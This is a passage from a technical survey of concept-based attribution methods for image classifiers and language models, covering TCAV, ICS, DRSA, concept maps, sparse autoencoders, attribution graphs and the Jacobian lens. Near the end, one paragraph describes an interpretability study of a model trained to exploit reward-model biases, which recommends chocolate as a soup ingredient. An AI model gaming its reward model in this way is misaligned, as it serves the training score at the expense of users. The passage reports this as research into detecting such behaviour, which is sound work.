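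BARS can be used to test whether a method credits a concept the network does not use. When Schrouff and colleagues changed the colour of a bar, the orientation network's probability changed by only 0.0011 on average. The sensitivity to colour was nevertheless positive in the first two layers and negative in the third. These sensitivities were smaller than those for orientation, but the TCAV score does not reflect their size, which is why colour could appear significant in two of the three layers. In four example pictures, ICS was close to 0 for colour, while for orientation it was about 0.5 in vertical bars and −0.5 in horizontal ones.

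To test ICS at the class level, Schrouff and colleagues average it over pictures and compare two networks. They take the concept's average in a network trained to recognise it and subtract the highest average for any class in a network for which the concept is irrelevant. A good measure should make this difference, the contrast, clearly positive. The ideal contrast for the TCAV score is 0.5, because the score should be 1 in the first network and 0.5 in the second.

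With a black baseline, the median ICS contrast for colour was 0.41, 0.45 and 0.56 in the three layers. The TCAV contrasts were 0.93, 0.00 and 1.00, and two of their three 95% intervals ran from 0 to 1. The ICS contrasts for orientation were also positive, at 0.33 to 0.42, but they are weaker evidence because a linear classifier detected orientation barely better than chance in the network trained on colour. The orientation vector there was close to random, so we would expect it to get little credit anyway.

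BAM is a more realistic test. Its pictures show an object, such as a dog, pasted at random onto a scene, such as a bedroom. There are ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene, and 90,000 training pictures, balanced so that the object does not predict the scene. Schrouff and colleagues fine-tuned one ResNet50 to name the object and another to name the scene. They report contrasts for six concepts (backpack, bird, dog, bamboo forest, bedroom and bowling alley), and the table gives the range of the medians for ICS:

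| Layer | Concept-forgetting baseline | Black picture | 50% baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last, before the softmax | 0.73 to 0.92 | 0.15 to 0.21 | 0.03 to 0.06 |
| Last convolutional block | 0.48 to 0.75 | 0.04 to 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Block before that | 0.06 to 0.53 | 0.00 to 0.02 | 0.00 |

In the last layer, the median TCAV contrast was 1.00 for bird and dog, 0.06 for bowling alley and 0.00 for the other three, so none was near the ideal of 0.5. ICS gave positive contrasts for all six with every baseline. This is good evidence that, at least in late layers, ICS is better than the TCAV score at separating concepts the network uses from those it ignores.

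The sizes of the ICS values are much less reliable. Switching from the concept-forgetting baseline to the 50% baseline reduced the last-layer contrasts by a factor of 12 or more for every concept, although the networks and concepts stayed the same. For the concept-forgetting results, Schrouff and colleagues subtracted 100 times the concept vector without requiring it to have length 1, so it is hard to judge how far the baseline is from anything the networks normally encounter. A statement such as "stripes contributed 20 percentage points" therefore means little without the baseline.

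Both tests are also easy in that every relevant concept is itself one of the classes the network recognises. They can't show whether ICS divides credit correctly between two concepts that both support a third class, such as stripes and hooves for a zebra.

### When an inaccurate vector hides a concept

ICS shrinks when the semantic vector is inaccurate, because both of its factors depend on v. In the formula with the squared cosine, an error that reduced the cosine from 0.9 to 0.3 would reduce the contribution by a factor of nine. The problem is worse when the layer has many units and there are few example pictures. On BARS, Schrouff and colleagues cut the number of examples per unit from 30 to 0.1, and the contrast fell from 45% to 15%. Making more examples by flipping the pictures and varying their colours and contrast helped in most layers of the BAM networks.

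A concept can therefore look unimportant simply because its vector is poor. Schrouff and colleagues studied the class "basketball" in EfficientNet-B3, another image classifier. The TCAV score was 1 for ball, hoop, floor and jersey, 0.91 for perceived race and 0.85 for perceived gender. ICS ranked the ball first, then the hoop, then the floor and jersey. Its scores for race and gender were indistinguishable from those of vectors trained on shuffled labels.

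The classifiers behind the vectors were about 99% accurate for the four game-related concepts, 94% for gender and only 75% for race. The low ICS for race could therefore come from a vector that represents race poorly rather than from a network that ignores race. Schrouff and colleagues caution that the result does not prove the network is unbiased.

The shuffled vectors from the permutation test can also be used to check a concept's score on a single picture. One computes ICS for the picture with each shuffled vector and checks whether the real concept's value lies outside that range. In three photographs of zebras at different distances, stripes scored higher the closer the zebra was, and "horse" scored lower. Zigzags and dots stayed near the shuffled range. Schrouff and colleagues chose these photographs by hand, so the examples illustrate the method but don't show how often it works. The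 single-picture scores were also helpful in their user study.

### Directions that give an exact sum

ICS starts with named concepts and loses the exact sum, but Chormai and colleagues keep it by starting with perpendicular directions that together cover all of feature space. They divide these directions into K groups and write each group as the columns of a matrix Uₖ. Each group spans a subspace, a part of feature space with fewer dimensions.

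They then insert a virtual layer into the network. It first computes Uₖᵀa, the list of projection scores on the directions in each group, and then puts the activation vector back together:

U₁U₁ᵀa + U₂U₂ᵀa + … + U_KU_Kᵀa = a

The next layer receives exactly what it received before, so the output doesn't change, unlike with concept whitening.

The relevance of a group, meaning its contribution to the score, is the dot product of two projections:

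Rₖ = (Uₖᵀa) · (Uₖᵀc)

Here c is the context vector, which describes how the network responds to each unit. It depends on the attribution method:

- For gradient times input, c is the gradient ∇h(a). By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the group's projection scores is Uₖᵀ∇h(a), and multiplying it by those scores gives Rₖ.
- For integrated gradients with a baseline of zero activations, c is the average gradient g.
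- For layer-wise relevance propagation, the entry for each active unit is its relevance divided by its activation, and the entry for each inactive unit is zero.

Shapley values don't fit this formula, so Chormai and colleagues approximate them.

If a group contains a single direction u, its relevance is (u · a)(u · c). With integrated gradients, this is the same product that ICS uses with a baseline of zero activations, and the two methods differ only in their directions. Perpendicular directions that cover the whole space preserve dot products, so the relevances add up to c · a.

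With a linear last layer and gradient times input, c is the class weight vector w, and the relevance becomes

R = (u · a)(u · w)

This is the projection score times the sensitivity. For the uncapped zebra score, it reproduces the earlier split in which the stripes vector lost its overlap with hooves:

| Direction | u · a | u · w | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | 3.4 | 2.6 | 8.84 |
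| (0.8, −0.6, 0, 0) | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Total | | | 10.30 |

The virtual layer's relevances sum exactly to the total of the chosen attribution method, so any error in that total carries over to them. In the saturating example, gradient times input gives c = 0, so the relevances sum to 0 although the score is 1. Integrated gradients give c = 1/3 and a total of 3 × 1/3 = 1, which matches the score.

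### Searching for relevant directions

Many sets of perpendicular directions give the same exact sum. Chormai and colleagues propose two ways of choosing one. Principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) looks for the direction of length 1 with the highest average relevance over many pictures of a class. We can write the relevance as

(u · a)(u · c) = ½ uᵀ(acᵀ + caᵀ)u

The best direction is then the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue of the average of acᵀ + caᵀ. An eigenvector of a matrix is a nonzero vector that the matrix simply multiplies by a number, called the eigenvalue. The d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues span the best d-dimensional subspace.

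PRCA builds on principal component analysis, the standard method, which uses a in place of c and so finds only strong activations. In the zebra picture, it would pick out grass, which has the strongest activation but no weight for the zebra class.

PRCA reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. For the zebra picture alone, the most relevant direction lies halfway between the directions of a and w, at about (0.73, 0.51, 0.40, 0.20). Its relevance is 12.7, which exceeds the whole score of 10.3, and a second direction contributes the remaining −2.4. The first direction still has an entry of 0.40 for the grass unit. A highly relevant direction can therefore include features the class doesn't use, and it may not have a simple name.

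If the last layer is linear and c = w for every picture, the average relevance depends only on the average activation vector. PRCA can then find at most one direction with positive average relevance, halfway between that average and w. PRCA is more useful in earlier layers, where the network's response varies between pictures.

Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA) divides the whole space into several subspaces, each of which should capture a different reason for the prediction. It sets negative relevances to zero and then combines the rest with two unusual averages:

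1. Across pictures, it takes the square root of the average square. Relevances of 4 and 0 give 2.83, while 2 and 2 give only 2. This favours subspaces that matter a lot in some pictures.
2. Across subspaces, it averages the square roots and squares the result. Values of 4 and 0 give 1, while 2 and 2 give 2. This discourages solutions in which one subspace takes all the relevance.

No formula gives the best solution, so the search starts from random perpendicular directions and alternates between improving the objective and making the directions perpendicular again. Different starts could therefore lead to different subspaces. Chormai and colleagues needed no concept labels. For each class, they used 10,000 activation vectors, taken from 20 grid positions in each of 500 training pictures.

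### What the names cover

For the "basketball" class in VGG16, DRSA with four subspaces separated the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball, judging by the pixel maps. Schrouff and colleagues had chosen ball, hoop, floor and jersey as their game-related concepts for the same class in a different network. Three of the four roughly match, but faces appear only in the result from DRSA, which is unsupervised.

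The names given to the subspaces are less exact than the sums of their contributions. Chormai and colleagues give each of the four subspaces a quarter of the layer's dimensions. The VGG16 layer they used has 512 units per grid position, so the label "faces" covers 128 directions, which may also respond to much else. The analyst also chooses the number of subspaces, and a different number would divide the reasons differently.

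Another of their examples shows that an imperfect name can still be useful. VGG16 relies partly on watermarks with Chinese characters to recognise cartons, and one of the four subspaces for "carton" captured these watermarks. In about 91% of pairs, its relevance was higher for the picture with a watermark than for the one without. Chormai and colleagues then added watermarks to a quarter of the pictures of similar objects, such as crates and envelopes, which lowered accuracy from about 82% to 76%. Subtracting the subspace's relevance from the carton score recovered 3.6 percentage points of accuracy.

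But the subspace also carried contributions unrelated to watermarks, especially negative ones. Chormai and colleagues therefore subtracted only the amount by which its relevance exceeded the average for carton pictures. Attributing all of the subspace's relevance to watermarks would have been partly wrong, even though the arithmetic was exact.

For a single decision, named vectors are preferable when the question concerns particular concepts, and DRSA is preferable when the question is open-ended. We can also combine them by splitting feature space into the subspace that the named vectors span and the subspace perpendicular to it. For the uncapped zebra score, stripes, hooves and grass together span the first three units and receive 9.8 points, which leaves 0.5 for the perpendicular subspace. Their total does not depend on how we divide the overlap between stripes and hooves. If the perpendicular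 subspace receives a large share of the score, running DRSA inside it could reveal which concepts to add to the dictionary.

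## Showing where in the image each concept counted

A concept map divides one concept's contribution among the positions in the image. If hooves contribute 6.8 points to a zebra score, the map shows whether those points came from the animal's legs or its striped back, which the total alone does not show.

### From an average to a map

In a network that averages just before its last layer, the activation vector a is the average of the vectors A(p) at the grid positions p. In IBD, a concept with weight s and semantic vector q contributes s(q · a). The dot product with an average is the average of the dot products, so

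s(q · a) = average over p of s(q · A(p))

The values s(q · A(p)) form the concept map, and their average exactly equals the contribution because averaging and the dot product are both linear. The equality would not hold if the network took the largest activation of each unit instead of the average.

Suppose the grid for the zebra picture has only four positions. With the weights found earlier (1 for stripes, 2 for hooves), the maps are:

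| Position | Activations | Stripes | Hooves | Residual | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | (0, 0, 6, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grass | (0, 0, 8, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Body | (10, 0, 0, 2) | 10 | 12 | 1 | 23 |
| Legs | (2, 8, 2, 2) | 2 | 15.2 | 1 | 18.2 |
| Average | (3, 2, 4, 1) | 3 | 6.8 | 0.5 | 10.3 |

The last column is the ordinary CAM heatmap, w · A(p). The three maps add up to it at every position because the class weights w are the weighted sum of the semantic vectors plus the remainder.

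The concept heatmaps add up to the CAM heatmap once each is multiplied by its weight s and the residual's map is included. Zhou and colleagues leave out both conditions when they write that summing the concept heatmaps reconstructs the CAM heatmap. They define the heatmaps as q · A(p), without s, and for the body these add up to only 10 + 6 = 16. Multiplying by the weights gives 22, and the residual's map adds the last point. In real explanations the residual's map is too large to leave out. For the topiary garden, it would make up 46% of the total. Its brightest region is also a good place to look for a concept that the dictionary lacks.

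In the table, the hooves map gives 12 points to the body, although the second unit, which distinguishes hooves from stripes, is inactive there. These points come from the overlap between the two semantic vectors. If we divide the activations among the concepts rather than dividing the class weights, stripes get 22 points on the body and hooves get none. At the legs, hooves get 26 points and stripes get −8.8. Each concept's total contribution differs by only 0.3 points between the two methods, but only dividing the class weights gives hooves any points on the body. Since similar totals can hide different maps, it is worth drawing both.

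How a map is displayed can also mislead. In a user study, Zhou and colleagues showed each heatmap as a mask over its brightest 20% of pixels. With this display, a concept that contributes 2% of the score covers as much of the image as one that contributes 40%. Using one colour scale for all the weighted maps and printing each concept's contribution beside its map avoids this problem.

### An airplane at a crosswalk

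In two examples from Zhou and colleagues, VGG16 recognised a crosswalk partly through the concept "airplane" and a market partly through "sofa". They treat both cases as evidence that the network may sometimes be right for the wrong reasons. ResNet18 gave the same labels but seemed to respond to more relevant concepts.

The single heatmap for VGG16 is a Grad-CAM map, because this network has several layers between the last convolutional layer and the class scores. Zhou and colleagues decompose Grad-CAM's averaged gradient, which serves as the weight vector for this one picture. The concept maps and the residual's map add up to the Grad-CAM map if the final ReLU isn't applied to each map first. In the second split above, for example, replacing −8.8 with zero would raise the sum at the legs from 18.2 to 27. Because the later layers are nonlinear, the Grad-CAM map doesn't necessarily add up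 to the class score. The percentage for "airplane" is therefore a share of a linear approximation to the score.

The separate airplane map helps narrow down what the "airplane" vector represents. If the map is bright on the painted lines, the vector may partly represent runway markings, which often appear near airplanes. If it is bright on a passing van, the vector more likely represents a long pale body with a row of windows. Runway markings would be a sensible, though badly named, reason for predicting a crosswalk, but a vehicle's body would be a cause for concern. The map alone can't confirm either interpretation, but it can help in choosing which other pictures to test.

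### From score to concept, then from concept to pixels

An earlier layer has a finer grid, but the simple division of an average no longer works. Chormai and colleagues therefore use an attribution method twice. The first step divides the score among the concepts, where Rₖ is the share for concept k. The second step treats Rₖ as the output to explain and divides it among the pixels, which gives Rₚₖ, the joint contribution of pixel p and concept k.

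Suppose a picture has two patches with values 1 and 2. A stripes detector adds them, giving 3, and a hooves detector copies the second, giving 2. The class score is 2 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 8. With gradient times input, the first step assigns 6 points to stripes and 2 to hooves. The second step divides each amount between the patches:

| | Stripes | Hooves | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First patch | 2 | 0 | 2 |
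| Second patch | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 6 | 2 | 8 |

The right column is the standard map. Gradient times input gives the same values in one step, because the score equals 2 times the first patch plus 3 times the second.

With layer-wise relevance propagation, the second step is a filtered backward pass. The program sends the score back to the chosen layer, sets all credit outside one concept to zero, and passes the remaining credit back to the pixels. It repeats this for each concept.

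The concept maps add up in a weak sense if all their values together equal the score, and in a strong sense if they also add up to the standard map at every pixel. Chormai and colleagues show that the strong sense holds for layer-wise relevance propagation, and for gradient times input when the network is piecewise linear, as ReLU networks are. The maps must also cover the whole layer, so with a dictionary of named concepts, the sum has to include a map for the part of the layer those concepts leave out.

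Integrated gradients and Shapley values generally give only the weak version. An exact calculation would require nesting one attribution inside another, which is slow. Chormai and colleagues instead hold the network's response to each concept constant during the second step.

In the two-step version of integrated gradients, the concept maps have the same total as the standard map but may not add up to it pixel by pixel. Suppose the pixels are x₁ = x₂ = 1, the concepts are h₁ = x₁x₂ and h₂ = x₂, and the score is h₁h₂ = 1. Ordinary integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give the pixels 1/3 and 2/3. The two-step version first gives each concept 1/2. It then splits the half from h₁ equally between the pixels and gives all of the half from h₂ to x₂, so the pixels get 1/4 and 3/4.

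For a basketball picture, the standard map from VGG16 combines everything that raised or lowered the "basketball" score. The four DRSA subspaces described earlier split it into separate maps, which are bright on the playing field, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball. Red pixels raised the score and blue pixels lowered it. If a pixel is red in one map and equally blue in another, the two cancel out in the standard map, so the separate maps can show evidence that is missing from it.

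A map that is bright on faces can't show whether the subspace responds to eyes, skin or round shapes, but comparing pictures of different classes helps. In a network that recognises butterflies, the map for one subspace was bright on the white dots on a monarch's wings and body, and also on the wings of an admiral, a different species. "White dots" is therefore a better name for that subspace than "monarch wing".

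### Using single channels as concepts

In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) use the same filtered backward pass but treat each channel (one unit's whole map of activations) as a concept. They therefore need no labelled examples and no search for directions. To name a channel, they look at the pictures in which it received the most relevance rather than those in which it was most active.

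For a bird that the network labelled "Northern Flicker", the standard map mainly highlighted the head, with its black eye and red stripe. In the channel maps, "red spot" and "black eyes" appeared on the head, two kinds of dots on the torso, and longer dots and stripes on the wings. Adding up the values in a channel's map gives its contribution. By this measure, the most relevant concept was a dotted texture, although a reader of the standard map would probably have named the head.

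The same sum can be taken over just part of the picture. Achtibat and colleagues divided the bird picture into superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels) and found the most relevant channels in each. The "red spot" channel ranked second in part of the tail, which has an easily missed red stripe.

Activation maps show where the network detected a concept, but relevance maps are needed to show which class the concept supported. In another example, several channels in a VGG16 network respond to buttons, and their activation maps look partly alike. For a picture of a remote control, the channels for round buttons counted in favour of "remote control", while one for rectangular keyboard keys counted against it. For a laptop, the signs were almost reversed.

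The method's weakness is its choice of concepts, since one channel can respond to several things. One channel helped the network recognise the classes "safe", "whistle" and "mop" from a watermark printed across the picture. But it also responded to a puma's whiskers and to spider webs, so "thin white strokes" describes it more accurately than "watermark". The filter can also select a direction instead of a channel, as Chormai and colleagues do by inserting a virtual layer.

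Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether such explanations help people. They trained one network to rely on a black border around the picture and another to ignore it. Participants, 25 for each explanation method, had to judge from the explanations whether the border had affected the prediction:

| Method | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Relevance Propagation | 89% | 73% |
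| Grad-CAM | 75% | 53% |
| Integrated gradients | 54% | 50% |

Guessing would give 50%. The concept-based explanations led to the best answers, although participants rated them the least clear. These explanations also included example pictures for each channel, so the maps may account for only part of this result. Participants also knew which artefact to look for, which made the task easier than discovering an unknown one.

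### Blocking units with a SeVec

Gu and Tresp use semantic vectors to sharpen the map for a whole class instead of drawing one map per concept. They start from two existing methods, gradient times input and guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation sends the gradient back towards the pixels, but at each ReLU it passes on only positive gradient values, and only through units that were active in the forward pass.

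The new method adds a condition at pool5, the last pooling layer of VGG16. A signal passes only if the unit's entry in the class's SeVec exceeds 0.5. As in the masking test, this threshold makes sense only if the SeVec is rescaled in some way that Gu and Tresp do not specify. Suppose signals of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 for "car" reach three active units whose rescaled entries are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7. Only the first and third signals continue. If the second unit responded to a bicycle beside the car, the bicycle becomes fainter in the map.

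For a picture with a car and a bicycle, the unfiltered methods produced similar maps for both classes. The filtered maps focused more on the correct object. The filter needs only one backward pass, whereas an earlier method that suppresses irrelevant units in every layer needs many.

To measure the improvement, Gu and Tresp generalised a test called the pointing game. In the original version, a map counts as a hit if its brightest point lies inside a hand-drawn box around the object. Gu and Tresp noticed that always pointing at the centre of the picture does surprisingly well. Their version keeps only the brightest part of the map, up to a chosen percentage of its total energy, and counts a hit if all of it lies inside the box. Accuracy is the share of hits.

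They ran this on ImageNet's validation images with AlexNet and VGG16, drawing each map for the image's true class. The filtered maps were more accurate than the unfiltered ones on both networks at every energy percentage they tried.

This is evidence that the filter helps locate objects, but only weak evidence that the maps are more faithful. The SeVec comes from many labelled pictures of the class, so the filter adds information about what the class normally looks like. Gu and Tresp cite a finding that guided backpropagation mostly recovers parts of the image, regardless of the decision. If the unfiltered maps for "car" and "bicycle" are almost the same, most of the difference between the filtered maps must come from the two SeVecs.

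The added knowledge can hide what a local explanation should reveal. Suppose VGG16 recognises a boat mainly from an unusual harbour sign. Few boat pictures contain such a sign, so the units that respond to it will have small entries in the SeVec. Blocking them moves the map from the sign to the boat, which improves the pointing game score but makes the explanation less accurate. If most boat pictures contain water, however, the filter keeps the units for water even when they are a shortcut.

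The filter might also favour certain positions, as vectors computed before averaging can. The activations at pool5 still form a grid, and Gu and Tresp do not mention averaging over it. The success of pointing at the centre suggests that objects in ImageNet pictures are often near it, so the SeVec's largest entries may be there too. Part of the gain could then come from darkening the edges. Two useful controls would be a filter made from a different class and one that keeps the same positions but shuffles the units.

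In the method's defence, the SeVec comes from the network's own activations, not from an outside drawing of the object. The main problem is that the method presents the filtered map as the whole explanation. Concept Relevance Propagation also blocks part of the backward signal, but treats the result as one part of the explanation among several. With gradient times input, one could do the same here by drawing a second map from the blocked signals, which would show the harbour sign that the filter removes from the first.

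### Other ways to place a concept

Visual-TCAV keeps the concept activation vector and adds a map of where the network detects the concept. It then uses integrated gradients to estimate how much the concept contributed to the class score.

CAVLI, described by Shukla (2025) in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, divides an image into superpixels and measures the overlap between those most closely associated with a concept, such as grassland, and those most involved in the decision, such as "cow". This is easy to understand, but a concept can overlap with the decision without contributing to it. For example, a superpixel on a zebra's leg contains both stripes and a hoof, so both concepts could overlap fully with the decision even if only one affected it.

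*CE-FAM* (2025) replaces labelled concept examples with CLIP. It adds a small branch to the classifier and trains it to reproduce CLIP's description of each picture from the averaged activations of several layers. The branch can then score any phrase. The method draws a map for a phrase as Grad-CAM does, but uses the gradient of the phrase's score rather than that of the class score. It chooses the layer where masking the most important channels lowers the phrase's score most. It calculates the concept's contribution separately, based on how much the same kind of masking lowers the class probability.

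The map therefore shows where the concept was detected, not how its contribution was distributed. The masked channels may also serve other concepts, in which case the contribution includes those concepts' effects. On Broden with ResNet50, the new method's average hit rate for concept regions was 0.247, compared with 0.199 for CLIP-Dissect, which assigns each concept to single channels. The new method did much better on objects (0.436 against 0.215) but worse on colours (0.114 against 0.270).

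### What one position in a late layer covers

Each cell in a concept map from a late layer depends on a much larger area of the picture than the patch it appears to describe. In VGG16, the last convolutional layer has a 14 by 14 grid for a 224 by 224 pixel picture, so when we enlarge the map and lay it over the picture, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels, or about 0.5% of the picture. But each 3 by 3 convolution also takes in neighbouring cells, so the area a cell depends on grows with every convolution. By this layer, it is up to 196 by 196 pixels, or about 77% of the picture.

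Pixels near the middle of this area usually matter more, because more paths through the network connect them to the cell. The map is therefore often roughly right, but a cell over a wall may be bright because of the sofa beside it.

The same problem affects IBD's semantic vectors, which come from classifiers trained on single cells. An "airplane" cell also contains information about the surrounding runway, and the classifier can use it. This is another way "airplane" could come to support "crosswalk".

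Continuing the attribution back to the pixels avoids assuming that the information in each feature-map cell came from the image patch at the same position. For the basketball picture, Chormai and colleagues also used an earlier layer of VGG16, where each position depends on an area only 92 pixels wide. The map can still be misleading if the attribution method distributes credit badly.

The assumption is even less safe for vision transformers, because every layer can mix information between the tokens of different patches. Suppose a grass token has a stripes score of 0 and a zebra token has a score of 10. If the next layer replaces the grass token with 70% of itself and 30% of the zebra token, its stripes score becomes 3, and a map of the scores shows stripes on the grass. Transformers usually add the mixed information to the original token instead of replacing it, which helps preserve position,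 but a token in a late layer still may not mainly describe its own patch.

CE-FAM arranges the tokens in a grid and treats them like the activation maps of a convolutional network. This produces a picture, but each token still contains information from other patches. Many vision transformers also compute the class score from an extra token that belongs to no patch. IBD's division into concept maps does not apply to these models, because their score is not an average over positions. One can still trace the score back through the layers that mix the tokens, or cover one patch at a time and measure how much each concept's contribution changes.

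## Explaining one output of a language model

A language model scores every possible next piece of text, much as an image classifier scores every class. The same steps therefore apply: finding directions for concepts, measuring them in an activation vector, and splitting one score among them. However, a language model has many activation vectors at once and makes a new prediction for every piece of text it writes.

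### From classes to tokens

The pieces of text are tokens, which can be words, word fragments or punctuation marks. At each token's position, a transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream. This vector starts by encoding little more than the token itself, and each layer adds its output to the vector. Attention layers bring in information from earlier positions. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are made of ordinary units, add the results of calculations that use only the information at that position.

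After the last layer, the model compares the final residual stream h with one weight vector for each token in its vocabulary. This unembedding vector, written u, does the job of the class weight vector:

score = u · norm(h)

In many models, norm divides h by its root mean square, the square root of the average of its squared entries. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A program then picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

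### Direct logit attribution

Because every layer adds to the residual stream, h is the sum of the starting vector and all the layers' outputs. Direct logit attribution takes the dot product of u with each of these terms and divides each result by the root mean square of h.

Suppose a model with four units per position completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The final residual stream is (4, 2, 4, 0), whose root mean square is 3. The unembedding vectors are (3, 0, 3, 0) for "Austin" and (0, 0, 3, 0) for "Sacramento".

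| Part of h | Vector | Austin | Sacramento | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 1 | (1, 1, 1, −1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Layer 2 | (3, 0, 0, 0) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Layer 3 | (0, 0, 3, 0) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | (4, 2, 4, 0) | 8 | 4 | 4 |

Layer 3 contributes as much to "Austin" as layer 2 does, but it doesn't help explain why "Austin" beat "Sacramento".

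We can also split the same score by direction. If (1, 0, 0, 0) represents Texas and (0, 0, 1, 0) represents capital cities, h contains 4 of each, and each adds 4 × 3 / 3 = 4 to the score for "Austin". The remainder, (0, 2, 0, 0), adds nothing.

Both splits are exact only if we treat the divisor of 3 as fixed. Removing layer 2 would change h to (1, 2, 4, 0) and the divisor, its root mean square, to about 2.29. The score for "Austin" would then fall by 1.45 points instead of the predicted 3, and the score for "Sacramento" would rise from 4 to 5.24. The lead of "Austin" would shrink by 2.69 points, much closer to the predicted 3. Here, the layer's contribution to the difference is a better guide to the effect of removing it than its contribution to a single score.

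Direct logit attribution credits each layer only with what it adds directly to the final score. If layer 3 responds to something that layer 1 detected, layer 3 gets all the credit for its own output. Similarly, an attention layer copies information about "Dallas" to the last position, so that layer gets the credit. The method can therefore miss the intermediate steps that people most want to know about.

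### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A layer is rarely a good concept, since it can add many kinds of information at once. A sparse autoencoder, the small extra network that rebuilds activation vectors from a few learned directions, can supply a dictionary instead. Each entry, called a feature, has two vectors. The encoder vector eᵢ determines how active the feature is, and the decoder vector dᵢ is what the feature adds to the reconstruction:

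fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · h + cᵢ)

h = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + error

Here cᵢ is a learned constant, and the second line omits a constant vector. The vectors eᵢ and dᵢ resemble the two kinds of semantic vector used for images. The vector eᵢ is used for detection, like a classifier vector, and dᵢ describes a change in the activations, like a difference of means.

On any one prompt, most features have an activation of zero. An activation of 3.5, like a projection score, can only be interpreted by comparing it with the feature's activations on other texts. A feature's label usually comes from the texts that activate it most, and it can be too broad or too narrow for a particular prompt. For example, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a Texas feature that responds to texts about the state's law and government. It was active on a question about the state's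 capital, to which law was barely relevant.

At the last layer, a feature contributes fᵢ(u · dᵢ), divided by the root mean square of h, to a token's score. Suppose the autoencoder gives the Texas direction a coefficient of 3.5 and the capital-city direction a coefficient of 3.8. They contribute 3.5 and 3.8 points to the score for "Austin". The error, (0.5, 2, 0.2, 0), contributes the remaining 0.7 points, about 9% of the score, which are the residual of the explanation.

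The error makes up 12% of the squared length of h, but its share of a score depends on the token. For a token with the unembedding vector (0, 3, 0, 0), the whole score of 2 would come from the error. A low average reconstruction error therefore doesn't guarantee a good explanation of a particular output. To find how much the error contributes to a token's score, one has to take the dot product of the error with that token's u.

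The error also has to stay in the calculation, because replacing h with its reconstruction would alter the model, as concept whitening does.

### Tracing contributions from feature to feature

Attribution graphs extend the split backwards from the output, through intermediate features, to the prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the method at Anthropic on an 18-layer model. Lindsey and colleagues then applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, in four steps:

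1. Replace the MLP units with 30 million learned features. These resemble autoencoder features, but they reproduce what the MLPs output instead of rebuilding their input.
2. Run the prompt and add error terms wherever the replacement differs from the original. Keep the original attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on each earlier one.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes directly to later features and to the output.
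4. Remove features and connections that contribute little, then group similar features by hand.

For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate a group labelled "say a capital", which raises the scores of capital cities' names in general. The Texas and "say a capital" groups both activate a "say Austin" group and also raise the score for "Austin" directly. The model also has a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypasses the Texas features.

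The researchers tested this account in the original model by pushing each group's activations below zero. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" mostly unchanged, and the model output other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model output words that were not capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model output "Sacramento".

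The Sacramento result is stronger evidence than the changes in other features. The intervention holds activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, which guarantees that some changes before that layer will match the graph, but not that the final answer will be the capital of the substituted state. Lindsey and colleagues also fixed their labels and groups before running the tests, which made it harder to fit the explanation to the results.

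But they report satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are selected successes. The method is therefore more likely to fail than to succeed on any particular output. The graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the last position, but not why attention selected that word. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains these patterns through interactions between features.

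A feature that contributes little can still decide the output if two answers have similar scores. In another case, Lindsey and colleagues studied a model trained to exploit known biases in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. One such bias favours chocolate in recipes. Asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "Chocolate". The features for reward-model biases contributed only weakly to this answer, less than ordinary recipe features did, but suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables".

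### A vector for every word in the vocabulary

Sparse autoencoders produce directions without names. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start with names instead, by finding a direction for every token in the vocabulary. At each layer ℓ, they measure how a small change in the residual stream at position t affects the final residual stream at the same position and all later ones:

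J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t), for t′ ≥ t

The average covers many positions in 1,000 prompts. The vector for a token is

v = Jᵀu

Apart from the final normalisation, v is the gradient of the token's score averaged over many texts. It resembles the sensitivity used for images, except that the averaging makes it a fixed direction. A gradient from one prompt would mix the model's general tendency to output a word with the word's particular use in that prompt.

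The method is called the Jacobian lens, after the matrix J. It interprets an activation vector by finding the tokens whose vectors have the highest dot products with it. An older method, the logit lens, applies the unembedding vectors directly to an intermediate layer, which is equivalent to treating J as the identity matrix. The two methods mostly agree in late layers, but the Jacobian lens gives readable results in earlier layers. Its results are still mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and in the last few they mainly reflect the next token.

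When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" ranks highly in the middle layers, although it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" vectors in the activations, leaving everything at right angles to both unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

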